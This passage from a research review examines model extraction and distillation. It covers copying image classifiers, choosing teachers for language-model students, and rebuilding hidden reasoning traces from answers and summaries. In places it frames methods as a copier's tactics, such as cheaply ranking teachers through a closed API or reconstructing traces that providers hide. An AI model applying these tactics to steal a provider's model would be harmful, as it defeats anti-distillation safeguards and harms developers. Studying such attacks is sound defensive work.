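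These figures measure the student's accuracy, not its fidelity. Zhang and colleagues treat the two as interchangeable because they found a correlation of 0.991 between them across all 389 models. But that correlation pools five datasets of very different difficulty, and an easy dataset raises both scores, so it doesn't show that accuracy and fidelity are correlated among the teachers for a single dataset.

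The accurate teachers in the collection also tended to be newer and differed from the others in size, design and training, so accuracy may not be what made them hard to copy. The copier was also fairly weak. On CIFAR-10, the students' average accuracy was only about 80% of the teachers' average, although each student had 25,000 original images with full probabilities. The pretrained ResNet-18 students in the 2025 experiments got above 93% from 20,000 images and labels alone. When Zhang and colleagues tried a larger student, its accuracy was lower still, by an average of 29% on CIFAR-10 and 47% on CIFAR-100, so it had probably not had enough training. Their result is good evidence about a copier who applies one low-effort training recipe to every target, but much weaker evidence about one who adapts the recipe until it works.

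The correlation reversed among weak models. The collection included 245 classifiers from security research, mostly research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model err. The CIFAR-10 models in this set fell into two groups, with a correlation of −0.36 among the more accurate models and +0.998 among the less accurate ones.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that poorly trained teachers behave differently, but the reversal is also partly arithmetic. Many of the weak teachers had students that agreed with them very closely, so each student's accuracy had to rise and fall with its teacher's, which gives a correlation close to 1. The positive correlation means that many of the weak teachers were easy to copy, but it isn't evidence that they became easier to copy as they improved.

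### Teachers built on foundation models

A foundation model is a large network that developers train on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks. Raj and Varma (2025), in *Examining the Threat Landscape*, tested whether classifiers built this way are easier to copy. The teachers, the models to be copied, were four ResNets pretrained on 1.2 million images and three vision transformers (ViTs) pretrained on 14 million. In the main experiment, Raj and Varma trained only the last layer of each teacher for its new task. The copier had 5,000 ImageNet photographs, saw only the teacher's top label, and built the student, or copy, on ViT-L/16, the largest of the seven networks.

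| Task | Accuracy of ResNet-18 teacher | Student's fidelity to it | Accuracy of ViT-L/16 teacher | Student's fidelity to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80.74% | 73.20% | 97.61% | 94.28% |
| Indoor-67 (67 kinds of room) | 54.70% | 40.22% | 87.39% | 60.52% |
| Caltech-256 (256 kinds of object) | 67.75% | 46.23% | 94.13% | 62.94% |

The stronger teacher was easier to copy on all three tasks. But someone copying the weaker CIFAR-10 teachers could still get an accurate model, even if it matched their answers less closely. The student that copied a ResNet-34 teacher agreed with it on only 77.85% of images but classified 88.92% correctly, compared with the teacher's 81.96%. The student must have been right and the teacher wrong in many of the cases where they disagreed.

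One objection is that the ViT-L/16 student and teacher had identical pretrained layers, so the student only had to learn the last one. Raj and Varma partly address this with an experiment in which every student had the same pretrained layers as its teacher. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 student reached a fidelity of 69.42% and the ViT-L/16 student 94.68%, so the quality of the shared layers also matters. Raj and Varma's explanation is that a strong foundation model separates the classes well even before it is adapted, so the last layer has little left to do and the student has little to learn.

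The effect was weaker when every layer of the teacher was retrained. On CIFAR-10, fidelity was between about 91% and 94% for all six teachers, in no clear order. On the other two tasks, the ViT teachers were usually easier to copy, but ViT-B/16 was harder to copy than two of the ResNets on Caltech-256. For developers who retrain the whole network, the extra exposure is probably smaller than the headline figure of 94.28% suggests.

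A weak student copied a strong teacher much less accurately than a stronger student did. A ResNet-34 student matched 25.44% of the answers of a ViT-B/16 teacher that classified indoor scenes and had only its last layer retrained, while a ViT-L/16 student matched 46.79%. With weaker teachers on the same task, the ResNet-34 student did about as well as the ViT students, and sometimes better. This resembles the capacity gap in language models.

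### Why the results differ

The student's pretraining accounts for much of the disagreement. In the experiments by Oliynyk and colleagues and by Raj and Varma, pretrained students usually copied the teacher more faithfully as the teacher improved. The SimpleNet student, which started from random weights, did not. The students in the 2023 study also seem to have started from random weights, since Zhang and colleagues attribute the better scores in some earlier work to pretrained networks. Oliynyk and colleagues advise copiers to follow the teacher's training strategy, and anyone can now download a pretrained image network.

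Task difficulty matters because it determines p. In the 2023 study, the ratio of average student accuracy to average teacher accuracy was 0.95 for house numbers, 0.80 for CIFAR-10 and 0.50 for ImageNet. A student that classifies 36% of images correctly can reproduce at most about half of the correct answers of a teacher that classifies 73% correctly. With p that low, most of the disagreement is over images that the teacher classified correctly. Removing a few of the teacher's mistakes therefore raises fidelity only slightly, and any further drop in p easily outweighs that gain. On an easy task, p stays close to 1, so most of the disagreement is over images that the teacher misclassified.

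The choice of images used for copying can also reverse the result. Besides the original photographs, Oliynyk and colleagues tried similar ones from CINIC-10, a harder collection, and artificial pictures from an image generator. With 45,000 CINIC-10 photographs, the ResNet-18 student's fidelity again rose with the teacher's accuracy, from 87.83% to 89.64% and 91.76%. With 45,000 artificial pictures, its fidelity fell from 78.78% to 77.28% and 74.00%. The SimpleNet student matched 51.01% of the best teacher's answers, compared with 68.35% of the weakest teacher's.

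The artificial pictures were too easy to show how well a student would match its teacher on real photographs. The ResNet-18 student agreed with the best teacher on 97.50% of new artificial pictures of the same kind but on only 74.00% of real photographs, so a copier who tested it only on the artificial ones would have had no warning of the drop. One possible reason for the reversal is that a very accurate teacher labels almost every easy picture correctly, so its answers reveal little about how it handles hard ones. Oliynyk and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

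These explanations fit the results, but no experiment has varied all three factors across a large set of teachers. The 2025 CIFAR-10 study tested many kinds of copier on only three teachers, while the 2023 study tested essentially one kind on hundreds. The wider literature can't fill this gap because few of its results are comparable. Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers and found that only a small fraction of the attacks could be compared, since researchers had made such different assumptions about the copier's data, budget and knowledge of the teacher.

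### Classifiers trained to resist manipulation

To be reliable in a security setting, a classifier must withstand adversarial examples as well as be accurate. *Careful What You Wish For* (Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães, 2022) tests whether training a classifier to withstand them makes it easier to copy. Among studies of classifiers, it is the most direct test of whether security conflicts with resistance to copying.

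The simplest way to make an adversarial example is to compute, for every pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would increase the model's error, and then shift each pixel a small distance ε in the harmful direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the original image, L is the model's error on it, and ∇ₓL is the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each pixel. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). A stronger method, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many such steps and keeps the total change within a limit. In adversarial training, the developer adds images altered in this way to the training set with their correct labels, so the model learns to ignore the changes.

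Khaled and colleagues trained ordinary and adversarially trained teachers on three datasets and copied them with the same method. For house numbers, the copier sent unrelated ImageNet photographs, received full probabilities, and trained a student with a different architecture. These are the results for the ordinary teacher and for the two teachers trained with ε = 0.10:

| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Fidelity after 15,000 queries | After 25,000 | After 50,000 |
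|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.14% | 57.50% | 72.01% | 84.84% |
| Adversarially trained, FGSM | 96.41% | 63.35% | 78.74% | 86.97% |
| Adversarially trained, PGD | 96.47% | 65.83% | 76.76% | 86.28% |

With a small budget, the robust teachers were clearly easier to copy. Across all their experiments, Khaled and colleagues report that copies of robust teachers reached up to 1.2 times the accuracy and fidelity of copies of ordinary ones, with less than three quarters of the queries. The advantage shrank as the budget grew. At 50,000 queries it was about two points for the teachers in the table, and one robust teacher, trained with larger changes, was slightly harder to copy than the ordinary one. The smaller differences deserve little weight, partly because the published scores for two robust teachers are identical at two budgets, which looks like a transcription error.

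Teacher accuracy can't explain the gap at 15,000 queries. The house-number teachers' accuracies were within 0.4 points of each other, which could change fidelity by at most 0.4 points if p and q stayed the same. The student must therefore have become better at reproducing the robust teachers' answers. Adversarial training changes both a model's decision boundary and its probabilities. Perhaps it makes them smoother and so easier to learn from a few examples, but the study didn't isolate the cause.

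Khaled and colleagues also found that copies of robust teachers resisted adversarial examples better than copies of ordinary ones, and concluded that robustness passes to the copy. This part of the evidence is weaker because their discussion indicates that they designed the altered images to fool the teacher. A copy with a different architecture may resist those images simply because they weren't designed to fool it. A stricter test would attack the copy directly. By contrast, *Extracting Robust Models with Uncertain Examples* (2023) reports that the copying methods of the time lost accuracy, lost robustness, or overfitted during robust training. It proposes a new method, Boundary Entropy Searching Thief, to capture both accuracy and robustness on a limited budget. A determined copier may therefore be able to reproduce a model's robustness, but ordinary copying doesn't reliably do so.

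Greater robustness does not always reduce copy resistance. Zhang and colleagues also tried FGSM on their public models and found that the more accurate ones were harder to fool. With a fairly large ε of 0.1, ResNet-1202, a very deep CIFAR-10 network, lost 16 points of accuracy, while its much smaller relative ResNet-20 lost 49. The more accurate models were also harder for the fixed ResNet-18 student to copy, so both kinds of protection increased together. FGSM is a weak attack, and a stronger one might narrow the difference. But the conflict Khaled and colleagues found seems to come from one method of making models robust, and it need not apply to robustness that comes with general capability.

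### What carries over to language models

The fidelity formula applies to any question with a single correct answer, including multiple-choice tests and maths problems, but it has no clear meaning for an essay or a long program. For a maths problem, q is probably very low, because there are many possible wrong numbers and two models that fail will seldom give the same one. Fidelity is then close to a·p, and a stronger teacher is easier to match only if the student can learn to solve the extra problems the teacher solves.

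These results don't contradict the finding by Busbridge and colleagues that stronger language models are harder to imitate, because that finding is about matching the teacher's full probabilities. A classifier's fidelity measures only how often the student's top label matches the teacher's, regardless of how confident each model is.

People who copy language models usually start from a capable open-weight model, so they resemble the pretrained students more than SimpleNet. But Raj and Varma's most successful student had its teacher's pretrained layers, and nobody outside the company can download the layers of a closed frontier model. Their result applies more directly to a business that adapts an open-weight model and sells access to it, because a copier who guesses which model the business started from only has to recover the adaptation.

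The skills that distinguish a frontier model are ones that weaker models lack. Copying them is closer to copying an ImageNet classifier with a small student than to copying a CIFAR-10 classifier with a good student, so p could be much lower. But a language model's answer contains far more than a label, and can include a worked solution that the student could not have produced. The finding that a mediocre teacher is nearly as useful as an excellent one therefore probably doesn't apply to language models.

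The result on adversarial training applies least to language models. To resist manipulation, a language model has to recognise malicious instructions in text, which has little in common with ignoring small changes to pixels, and developers train for it differently. It would take experiments on language models to show whether that training also makes them easier to copy.

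## Experiments on language models with teachers of different strength

When researchers vary only the teacher and keep the student the same, the strongest language model is often not the best teacher. This is clearest for small students, and most students in these experiments are small, with few above 14 billion parameters. The result also depends on the training method and on how the copier handles the teacher's wrong answers.

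### Eleven teachers and five students

Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, had 11 reasoning models solve the same 5,000 maths problems. They then trained five students on each teacher's written solutions and tested them on four sets of competition problems. The students were base models, which have gone through pretraining but not through training to follow instructions. Every teacher supplied 5,000 solutions, including wrong ones, so none had an advantage in the amount of data. These are the average scores for seven of the teachers and their students:

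| Teacher | Parameters | Teacher's score | Qwen-3-14B student | Llama-3.1-8B student | Qwen-2.5-7B student | Qwen-3-4B student | Qwen-2.5-3B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671B | 91.1 | 77.1 | 28.1 | 47.3 | 55.8 | 29.6 |
| Qwen-3-235B-Thinking | 235B | 91.2 | 71.8 | 22.0 | 45.0 | 53.4 | 26.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120B | 88.3 | 66.7 | 15.2 | 40.7 | 47.9 | 22.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 32B | 85.2 | 77.4 | 27.1 | 52.0 | 61.2 | 33.0 |
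| Qwen-3-30B-Thinking | 30B | 92.3 | 77.2 | 26.7 | 50.0 | 58.8 | 31.2 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 8B | 82.5 | 74.6 | 26.5 | 52.0 | 61.2 | 34.2 |
| Qwen-3-4B-Thinking | 4B | 87.3 | 76.8 | 28.2 | 51.8 | 61.9 | 33.3 |

QwQ-32B scored about 6 points lower than the two largest teachers but often taught students better. All five students scored 5 to 8 points higher when trained on its solutions than on those of Qwen-3-235B-Thinking. DeepSeek-R1 was 3 to 5 points worse than QwQ-32B as a teacher for the three smallest students, about equal for Qwen-3-14B, and one point better for Llama-3.1-8B. Guha, Marten and colleagues had already reported in *OpenThoughts* (2025) that QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1. With the smallest teacher, which has 4 billion parameters, every student scored within a point of its best result with any teacher.

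Across all 11 teachers, the rank correlation between the teacher's score and the student's was 0.49 for the 14-billion-parameter student but close to zero for the 3-billion-parameter student. The teacher's parameter count predicted almost nothing about the student's score.

The teachers also differed in ways other than strength. Despite its high score, GPT-OSS-120B produced some of the worst students, as did the smaller GPT-OSS-20B. Yang and colleagues suggest that the terse, unusual phrasing of GPT-OSS-20B's solutions made them hard for students to follow. Many of the better teachers belong to the Qwen family, as do four of the five students. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3-235B-Thinking wrote particularly long solutions. The tests cut answers off at 32,768 tokens, which could penalise a student that had learned to write at length.

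A comparison of text-search models in *Parameter-Efficient Retrievers for Polish and European Languages* (2026) has similar problems. The four teachers scored between 69.5 and 72.9, and their students ranked in the reverse order, from 64.5 for the weakest teacher's student to 61.6 for the strongest teacher's. The teachers were so close in strength that differences in design probably mattered more than capability.

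The amount of data can matter more than the choice of teacher. Yang and colleagues combined one set of solutions from each teacher, 55,000 in total. Llama-3.1-8B scored 41.5 after training on the combined set, compared with 28.2 with its best single teacher. Qwen-3-14B scored only 72.7 with the combined set, lower than its scores with several of the individual teachers.

### Predicting a good match

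Yang and colleagues argue that the most useful solutions are unfamiliar to the student without being alien to it. They measure this with two numbers for each token. Surprisal is −log p, where p is the probability that the student gave to the token, so it is high for tokens that the student did not expect. Rank is the token's position in the student's list of candidates, starting at 1 for the most probable. The rank-surprisal ratio of a whole solution is:

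RSR = Σ min(rank, 100) / Σ surprisal

A lower ratio indicates a better match. Suppose the student gave a token a probability of 0.9 and ranked it first. The token's surprisal is 0.11 and its own ratio is 9.5, which is high because the student has little to learn from it. A token with a probability of 0.0001 and a rank of 100 has a surprisal of 9.2 and a ratio of 10.9, which is high because the token is too far from what the student would generate. A token with a probability of 0.1 and a rank of 2 has a surprisal of 2.3 and a ratio of 0.87, which is low because the student gave the token a fairly low probability but still ranked it near the top.

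The ratio's rank correlation with the students' final scores averaged 0.86 in absolute value, compared with 0.23 for the teacher's own score. The high correlation may come partly from a well-chosen cap on rank, because it drops to about 0.70 with a cap of 50 or no cap. Yang and colleagues also trained their students only on maths.

Someone copying a closed model could use the ratio, since it requires only the text of the teacher's answers and the copier's own student model. In these experiments, the ratio predicted the results about as well with 200 solutions from each teacher as with 5,000. A copier could therefore compare several teachers on small samples before making most of their queries to one.

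Yang and colleagues also used the ratio to pick the best of 33 solutions to each problem, drawn from several teachers. Qwen-2.5-7B scored 53.2 with this method, compared with 52.0 from its best single teacher. The method costs much more, because a copier would have to buy 165,000 solutions to end up with 5,000.

### Why another study favoured stronger teachers

Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase are more positive about strong teachers in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*. They first repeated earlier maths experiments and added the students' scores before distillation. The students were instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, and one comparison used teachers with 3 and 72 billion parameters from the same family. Most of the students became worse at maths after distillation, so the original comparison had mainly shown which teacher reduced their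 scores less.

Yang and colleagues do not report their student models' scores before training, so their results rank the teachers but do not show how much any student improved. Base models probably had more room to improve than instruction-tuned models.

Kajitsuka and colleagues also re-examined mixing solutions from weak and strong teachers as a remedy for the capacity gap. The students in the original test of this method received only a tenth as many training updates as the students they were compared with. Once Kajitsuka and colleagues equalised the settings, solutions from the 72-billion-parameter teacher alone worked at least as well as the mixture.

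They then turned to 15 puzzle tasks from a collection called BIG-Bench Hard, choosing tasks on which the teachers led the students by more than 30 points on average. The students had 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Averaging the published scores over all tasks and students gives the following results for two Qwen2.5 teachers:

| Teacher | Teacher's score | Correct solutions supplied | Students before | Students after | Share of the gap recovered |
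|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | 81.4 | 1,769 | 43.3 | 67.5 | 63% |
| 72B | 89.0 | 1,928 | 43.3 | 68.0 | 54% |

The shares are approximate, because the scores before training cover all the questions and those after training cover only the held-out ones. On average, the stronger teacher produced slightly better students but outscored them by more. The smallest student, with 0.5 billion parameters, did worse with the stronger teacher, scoring 45.2 compared with 49.7 with the weaker one. The three larger students each scored about 2 points higher with the stronger teacher.

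Kajitsuka and colleagues accept that the capacity gap exists, and in this comparison they saw signs of it on 8 of the 11 tasks where distillation reliably helped. They still recommend the stronger teacher when distillation works and the candidate teachers differ substantially on the task. The best example is Dyck Languages, a puzzle where the model must close a sequence of brackets. The 72-billion-parameter teacher solved 90 of the 150 training puzzles and the 14-billion-parameter teacher solved 49. A 1.5-billion-parameter student averaged 49.7% over three runs after learning from the stronger teacher and 13.0% after learning from the weaker one. Most of the other results come from single runs on about 100 test questions per task, so small differences deserve little weight.

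The stronger teacher's advantage came mainly from the number of correct solutions it supplied. When Kajitsuka and colleagues kept only the bracket puzzles that both teachers had solved, the average difference between their students fell from 18.5 points to 3.25. Over all 15 tasks, the same restriction reversed the ranking, with the weaker teacher's students averaging 65.7 and the stronger teacher's students 64.3.

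The treatment of wrong answers therefore helps to explain why the two studies disagree. Kajitsuka and colleagues discarded them, so a teacher that often failed supplied fewer examples, while Yang and colleagues kept them, so a weak teacher supplied as many examples as a strong one. Wrong solutions may also be useful for training. When Yang and colleagues chose only from correct solutions whenever a problem had any, the students' average score fell slightly, from 51.3 to 50.7. A stronger teacher's higher accuracy matters most when the copier discards wrong answers, or when failed attempts at a task contain little worth imitating.

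### Starting with a weaker teacher

A copier can also combine teachers. In *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained students first on a weaker teacher's solutions to easy problems and then on a stronger teacher's solutions to hard ones. One student, with 0.5 billion parameters, initially solved 41.4% of GSM8K's school maths problems. Its score rose to 44.9% with only a 3-billion-parameter teacher, 44.6% with only a 7-billion-parameter teacher, and 48.5% with the combined method.

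The order seems to matter, because the student reached only 45.1% in a variant that gave the easy problems to the stronger teacher and the hard ones to the weaker teacher. Cao and colleagues also trained the student on only the hardest fifth or only the easiest fifth of the problems. The 7-billion-parameter teacher worked better for the hard problems and the 3-billion-parameter teacher for the easy ones, but each difference was less than a point.

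This method needs only written answers, so it would work through an ordinary API. It gives a small copier a reason to query a strong model even if that model would be no better than a weaker one as the only teacher. The copier can query the strong model only on hard problems and use a cheaper model for the rest.

### Correcting the student's own attempts

*DOPD* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested on-policy distillation, where the teacher scores what the student writes, with Qwen3-0.6B as the student and three larger models from the same family as teachers. Before training, the student averaged 26.2 on eight tests of general knowledge, reasoning and coding.

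| Teacher | Teacher's score | Gain, ordinary method | Share recovered | Gain, new method | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.1 | 5.5 | 43% | 11.9 | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B | 51.6 | 4.7 | 19% | 13.7 | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.8 | 3.5 | 13% | 14.1 | 53% |

As the teacher improved, the student gained less with the ordinary method but more with the new one, although it still recovered a smaller share of the gap. The capacity gap therefore depends partly on how the copier trains, and better methods could weaken whatever protection it offers.

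The new method gives the teacher hints about each problem. It then compares the teacher's confidence in each token with that of a copy of the student given the same hints. It corrects the student most strongly where the teacher is much more confident than this copy. GPT-5.4 wrote the hints, so part of the improvement may come from GPT-5.4 instead of the teacher.

A teacher can also score higher than the student without having anything new to teach it. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) used a 1.5-billion-parameter student that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. One of its teachers was the same model after additional reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. The student closed more than 80% of the score gap with this teacher. Another teacher, a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled in the same way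 as the student, scored slightly higher than the first, but the student did not improve at all with it.

Li and colleagues suggest that the larger model had learned from the same data as the student and had only fitted it better. A 7-billion-parameter model with additional reinforcement learning was a much more effective teacher. The researchers also reversed the experiment, using the original 7-billion-parameter model to teach the improved 1.5-billion-parameter model. The student fell back to roughly its level before reinforcement learning, even though its teacher scored slightly higher than it did.

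How a developer makes a model stronger may therefore affect how easily it can be copied more than how much stronger it becomes. If this holds for larger models, skills that developers add through reinforcement learning could be relatively easy to pass on. But the student and teacher models in Li and colleagues' experiments were closely related, and someone copying a closed model usually cannot arrange that. Li and colleagues also found that a student benefits from a teacher that reasons in a similar way. First training one student on 200,000 of its teacher's written responses reduced the mismatch and improved the result.

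Two other studies support matching the teacher to the student. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the best of four teachers was neither the strongest nor the easiest to mimic. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) measured the quality of the teacher's corrections instead of the student's final score. For a 0.6-billion-parameter student, the best corrections came from the student itself when it could see a correct solution. For a 1.7-billion-parameter student, an 8-billion-parameter teacher did better on one test, a set of yes-or-no questions.

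On-policy distillation needs token probabilities, which closed APIs seldom provide. Li and colleagues found that using only the probability of each token the student chose worked about as well as using probabilities for up to 64 candidates. An API that scored text supplied by the customer would therefore be enough, even if it returned no probabilities for other tokens.

The method also becomes less reliable on long answers. When Li and colleagues had the teacher take over a student's solution after 1,000 tokens, the teacher was 37 percentage points more accurate than the student continuing alone. After 16,000 tokens, its advantage was only 2 points. Skills that involve long sequences of actions may therefore be difficult to copy, even from a very capable teacher.

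### Students closer to the teacher's size

In *Ministral 3* (2026), the French developer Mistral reports that a 14-billion-parameter student learned more during pretraining from Mistral Small 3.1, which has 24 billion parameters, than from the much stronger Mistral Medium 3. This may be because Mistral had made the student by removing parts of Mistral Small 3.1, so the two were already closely related. Mistral also reports that its students benefited from the stronger teacher in later training, which teaches models to follow instructions, but it gives no figures.

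*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) reports that weaker teachers can improve stronger students during pretraining, and that making the teacher larger or training it longer can make the student worse. Even a large student therefore may not benefit from the strongest available teacher. Mistral's result for later training is more relevant to outsiders, who usually start with a pretrained model, but Mistral used the teacher's token probabilities at that stage too.

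### What has changed since 2023

Earlier experiments suggested that copying a strong model would transfer little of its skill. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged the copies competitive with ChatGPT, but more targeted tests showed little or no progress on tasks that the training data did not cover well. The copies had learned ChatGPT's style but not its factual accuracy.

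Gudibande and colleagues used up to 150 million tokens, while 5,000 solutions in Yang and colleagues' experiment contain about 45 million on average, so the amount of text does not explain the better results since then. The content does differ, since a long solution to a maths problem gives the student a method to imitate, while a short chat answer may contain only the conclusion.

Student models have also improved. After training on the same number of DeepSeek-R1 solutions, Qwen-3-4B scored 55.8, while Llama-3.1-8B, an older model with twice as many parameters, scored 28.1. Yang and colleagues suggest that the Llama model had seen less reasoning in its earlier training. A copier's results may therefore improve as open-weight models do, even if the teacher stays the same.

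The recent results do not overturn the 2023 finding about tasks outside the training data. Kajitsuka and colleagues trained and tested their students on the same kinds of puzzle. Yang and colleagues provide some evidence of wider transfer, because they also tested their maths-trained students on difficult science questions. Qwen-3-14B scored 55.1 on these questions after training on the solutions with the lowest rank-surprisal ratios and 48.5 after training on randomly chosen ones. Without a score from before training, it is unclear how much of this ability came from the teachers.

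### Which copiers benefit from a stronger teacher

The table below shows the main comparisons. Gains are in points on each study's own tests, so they can be compared within a row but not between rows.

| Study | Student | Training data | Weaker teacher and gain | Stronger teacher and gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B | 5,000 solutions | QwQ-32B: unknown (final score 52.0) | DeepSeek-R1: unknown (final score 47.3) |
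| Kajitsuka and colleagues | Four Qwen2.5 models, 0.5B to 7B | 1,769 or 1,928 correct solutions | 14B: 24.2 | 72B: 24.7 |
| Cao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B | GSM8K training problems | 3B: 3.5 | 7B: 3.2 |
| Yu and colleagues, ordinary method | Qwen3-0.6B | About 32,000 prompts | 1.7B: 5.5 | 8B: 3.5 |
| Yu and colleagues, new method | Qwen3-0.6B | About 32,000 prompts | 1.7B: 11.9 | 8B: 14.1 |
| Li and colleagues | R1-Distill-1.5B | About 17,000 prompts | Same model after reinforcement learning: over 80% of the gap | R1-Distill-7B: none |

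These experiments mostly measure how much a student learns from a given number of queries. By that measure, stronger language models are not generally easier to copy. They are often harder to copy for students with fewer than a billion parameters, and the results for students with several billion are mixed. Someone training a small student will often do as well with a mid-sized teacher as with a stronger one.

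The experiments provide much less evidence about how useful a finished copy is. Anyone can download all 11 teachers that Yang and colleagues used. The smallest, with 4 billion parameters, scored 87.3, almost 10 points more than the best student trained from any single teacher. Someone who wanted a model for competition maths would have done better to download that teacher than to train any of the students. This could be different if the teacher were a closed frontier model with skills that no free model has.

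The results also don't show that stronger models expose more information through their interfaces, because the researchers had either complete written solutions or token probabilities from every teacher.

Rival laboratories would train much larger students than these. Students taught by DeepSeek-R1 scored about 5 points lower than those taught by QwQ-32B when they had 4 or 7 billion parameters, but only 0.3 points lower when they had 14 billion. With the largest student, Qwen-3-235B-Thinking was still more than 5 points behind QwQ-32B as a teacher, so size did not remove every mismatch. A student with several hundred billion parameters would probably have less difficulty following a frontier model's solutions, but none of these experiments tested one.

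Such a laboratory would also be interested in tasks that weaker models rarely solve. The bracket puzzles suggest that a stronger teacher has its greatest advantage on these tasks, because more of its answers are correct, so the copier gets more usable examples from the same number of queries.

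## Experiments on what a model's visible reasoning adds to a copy

Many capable models now write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. In the experiments in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026), DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces averaged about 6,100 tokens per question. One query could therefore give a copier far more to train on than a short answer would. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes traces as a prime target in its brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* both describe campaigns to obtain them.

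Leading closed models usually return only an answer and a summary of the reasoning. Full traces are clearly better training data than unmodified summaries. It is less clear how much of that advantage remains after the copier reconstructs the missing reasoning or trains the student further.

### Full traces and summaries from Claude Opus 4.8

Anthropic tested this on Claude Opus 4.8 and published the result in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), which announced new safeguards. According to a Chinese news report on the announcement, 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a student trained on the model's full traces scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, and one trained on summarised traces scored 71.8%. The benchmark has 500 real problems from open-source software projects, so the 8.6-point difference is 43 problems.

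许 doesn't give the student's score before training, so the share of the gap recovered is unknown. The missing number matters a great deal, as these invented starting scores show:

| Student before training | Gain with full traces | Gain with summaries | Summary gain as a share of full-trace gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40.4 | 31.8 | 79% |
| 60 | 20.4 | 11.8 | 58% |
| 70 | 10.4 | 1.8 | 17% |

A copier with only summaries, not the full traces, would still get most of the benefit if the student started at 40, but almost none if it started at 70.

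The summaries may not account for all of the 71.8% either. A coding model also issues commands and edits files, and the customer's software has to receive these actions to carry them out, so a copier can train on them even if the provider hides all the reasoning. The web-browsing student described earlier lost only about 8 points when it trained without the traces.

OpenAI reports a similar comparison in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026. According to O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, students learned coding and defensive security work better from exact traces than from high-level summaries, and the advantage remained after light reinforcement learning. O'Shei gives no scores. Both companies hide their traces and so have a reason to emphasise their value, but academic experiments also find that summaries are a poor substitute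 when the copier trains on them directly.

### Why an answer and a summary reveal so much

A copier can use another model, called the reconstructor here, to write a full line of reasoning that fits the question, the summary and the answer. The student then trains on that reasoning instead of the summary.

This is much easier than solving the problem from scratch. Suppose the question asks for the last digit of 7²²², the answer is 9, and the summary mentions a repeating pattern in the last digits. A weak model might never have thought to look for a pattern. With that hint, it only has to work out that the last digits repeat 7, 9, 3, 1 and that 222 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the answer is the second digit in the pattern, 9. If the model makes a mistake, it will probably get a digit other than 9 and can try again.

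In terms of probability, let x be the question, y the answer, b the summary and t a possible trace. Then:

P(t | x, y, b) ∝ P(t | x) × P(y, b | t, x)

P(t | x) is the probability of the trace given only the question. P(y, b | t, x) is the probability that this trace would lead to the answer and summary the copier saw. This second probability is close to zero for traces that reach another answer or use another method, so it rules out most of the ways a weak model could go wrong.

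How many possible methods can be ruled out depends on what the provider shows. A number alone rules out few, and a wrong argument can lead to the right number by luck. The visible answers in these experiments often contain more than a number. Zhang and colleagues quote GPT-5.4 mini's answer to a vector problem, which includes the whole calculation.

The answer and summary usually leave out the approaches that the teacher tried and abandoned, and any checks it made. A trace reconstructed from them is therefore not a record of what the teacher did. This matters to a copier only if the missing parts would have taught the student something.

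### Reconstructed traces from R1 and GPT-5.4 mini

Zhang and colleagues first used DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher, because its real traces are public and they could compare the two kinds of training data. They took 10,000 questions about maths, science, programming and logic, and trained two students, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, both already tuned to follow instructions. The reconstructor had learned what traces look like from a much weaker model with 1.5 billion parameters. These are the students' scores on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and JEEBench, a set of physics, chemistry and maths problems:

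| Training data | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, MATH500 | Llama, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 28.3 | 42.1 | 16.6 |
| Answers | 61.0 | 21.6 | 44.0 | 17.2 |
| Answers and summaries | 63.0 | 24.0 | 45.8 | 18.2 |
| Traces reconstructed from answers | 66.4 | 29.7 | 44.8 | 16.3 |
| Traces reconstructed from answers and summaries | 71.8 | 36.3 | 50.2 | 24.2 |
| R1's real traces | 72.2 | 43.7 | 59.6 | 23.8 |

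R1 scored 91.6 on MATH500 and 87.1 on JEEBench. On JEEBench, the Qwen student closed 26% of its gap with R1 when trained on real traces and 14% when trained on traces reconstructed with the help of summaries. On MATH500, the Llama student closed 35% of its gap with real traces and 16% with reconstructed ones. In these two cases, reconstructed traces gave the copier about half the benefit of real ones. They worked as well as real traces for Llama on JEEBench. They also nearly matched real traces for Qwen on MATH500, but that means little because real traces raised Qwen's score by only one point.

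Most of the benefit depended on the summaries. Without them, the Qwen student recovered only 2% of its gap on JEEBench. This gives providers some reason to consider what their summaries contain, even though a better reconstruction method later gained more from answers alone.

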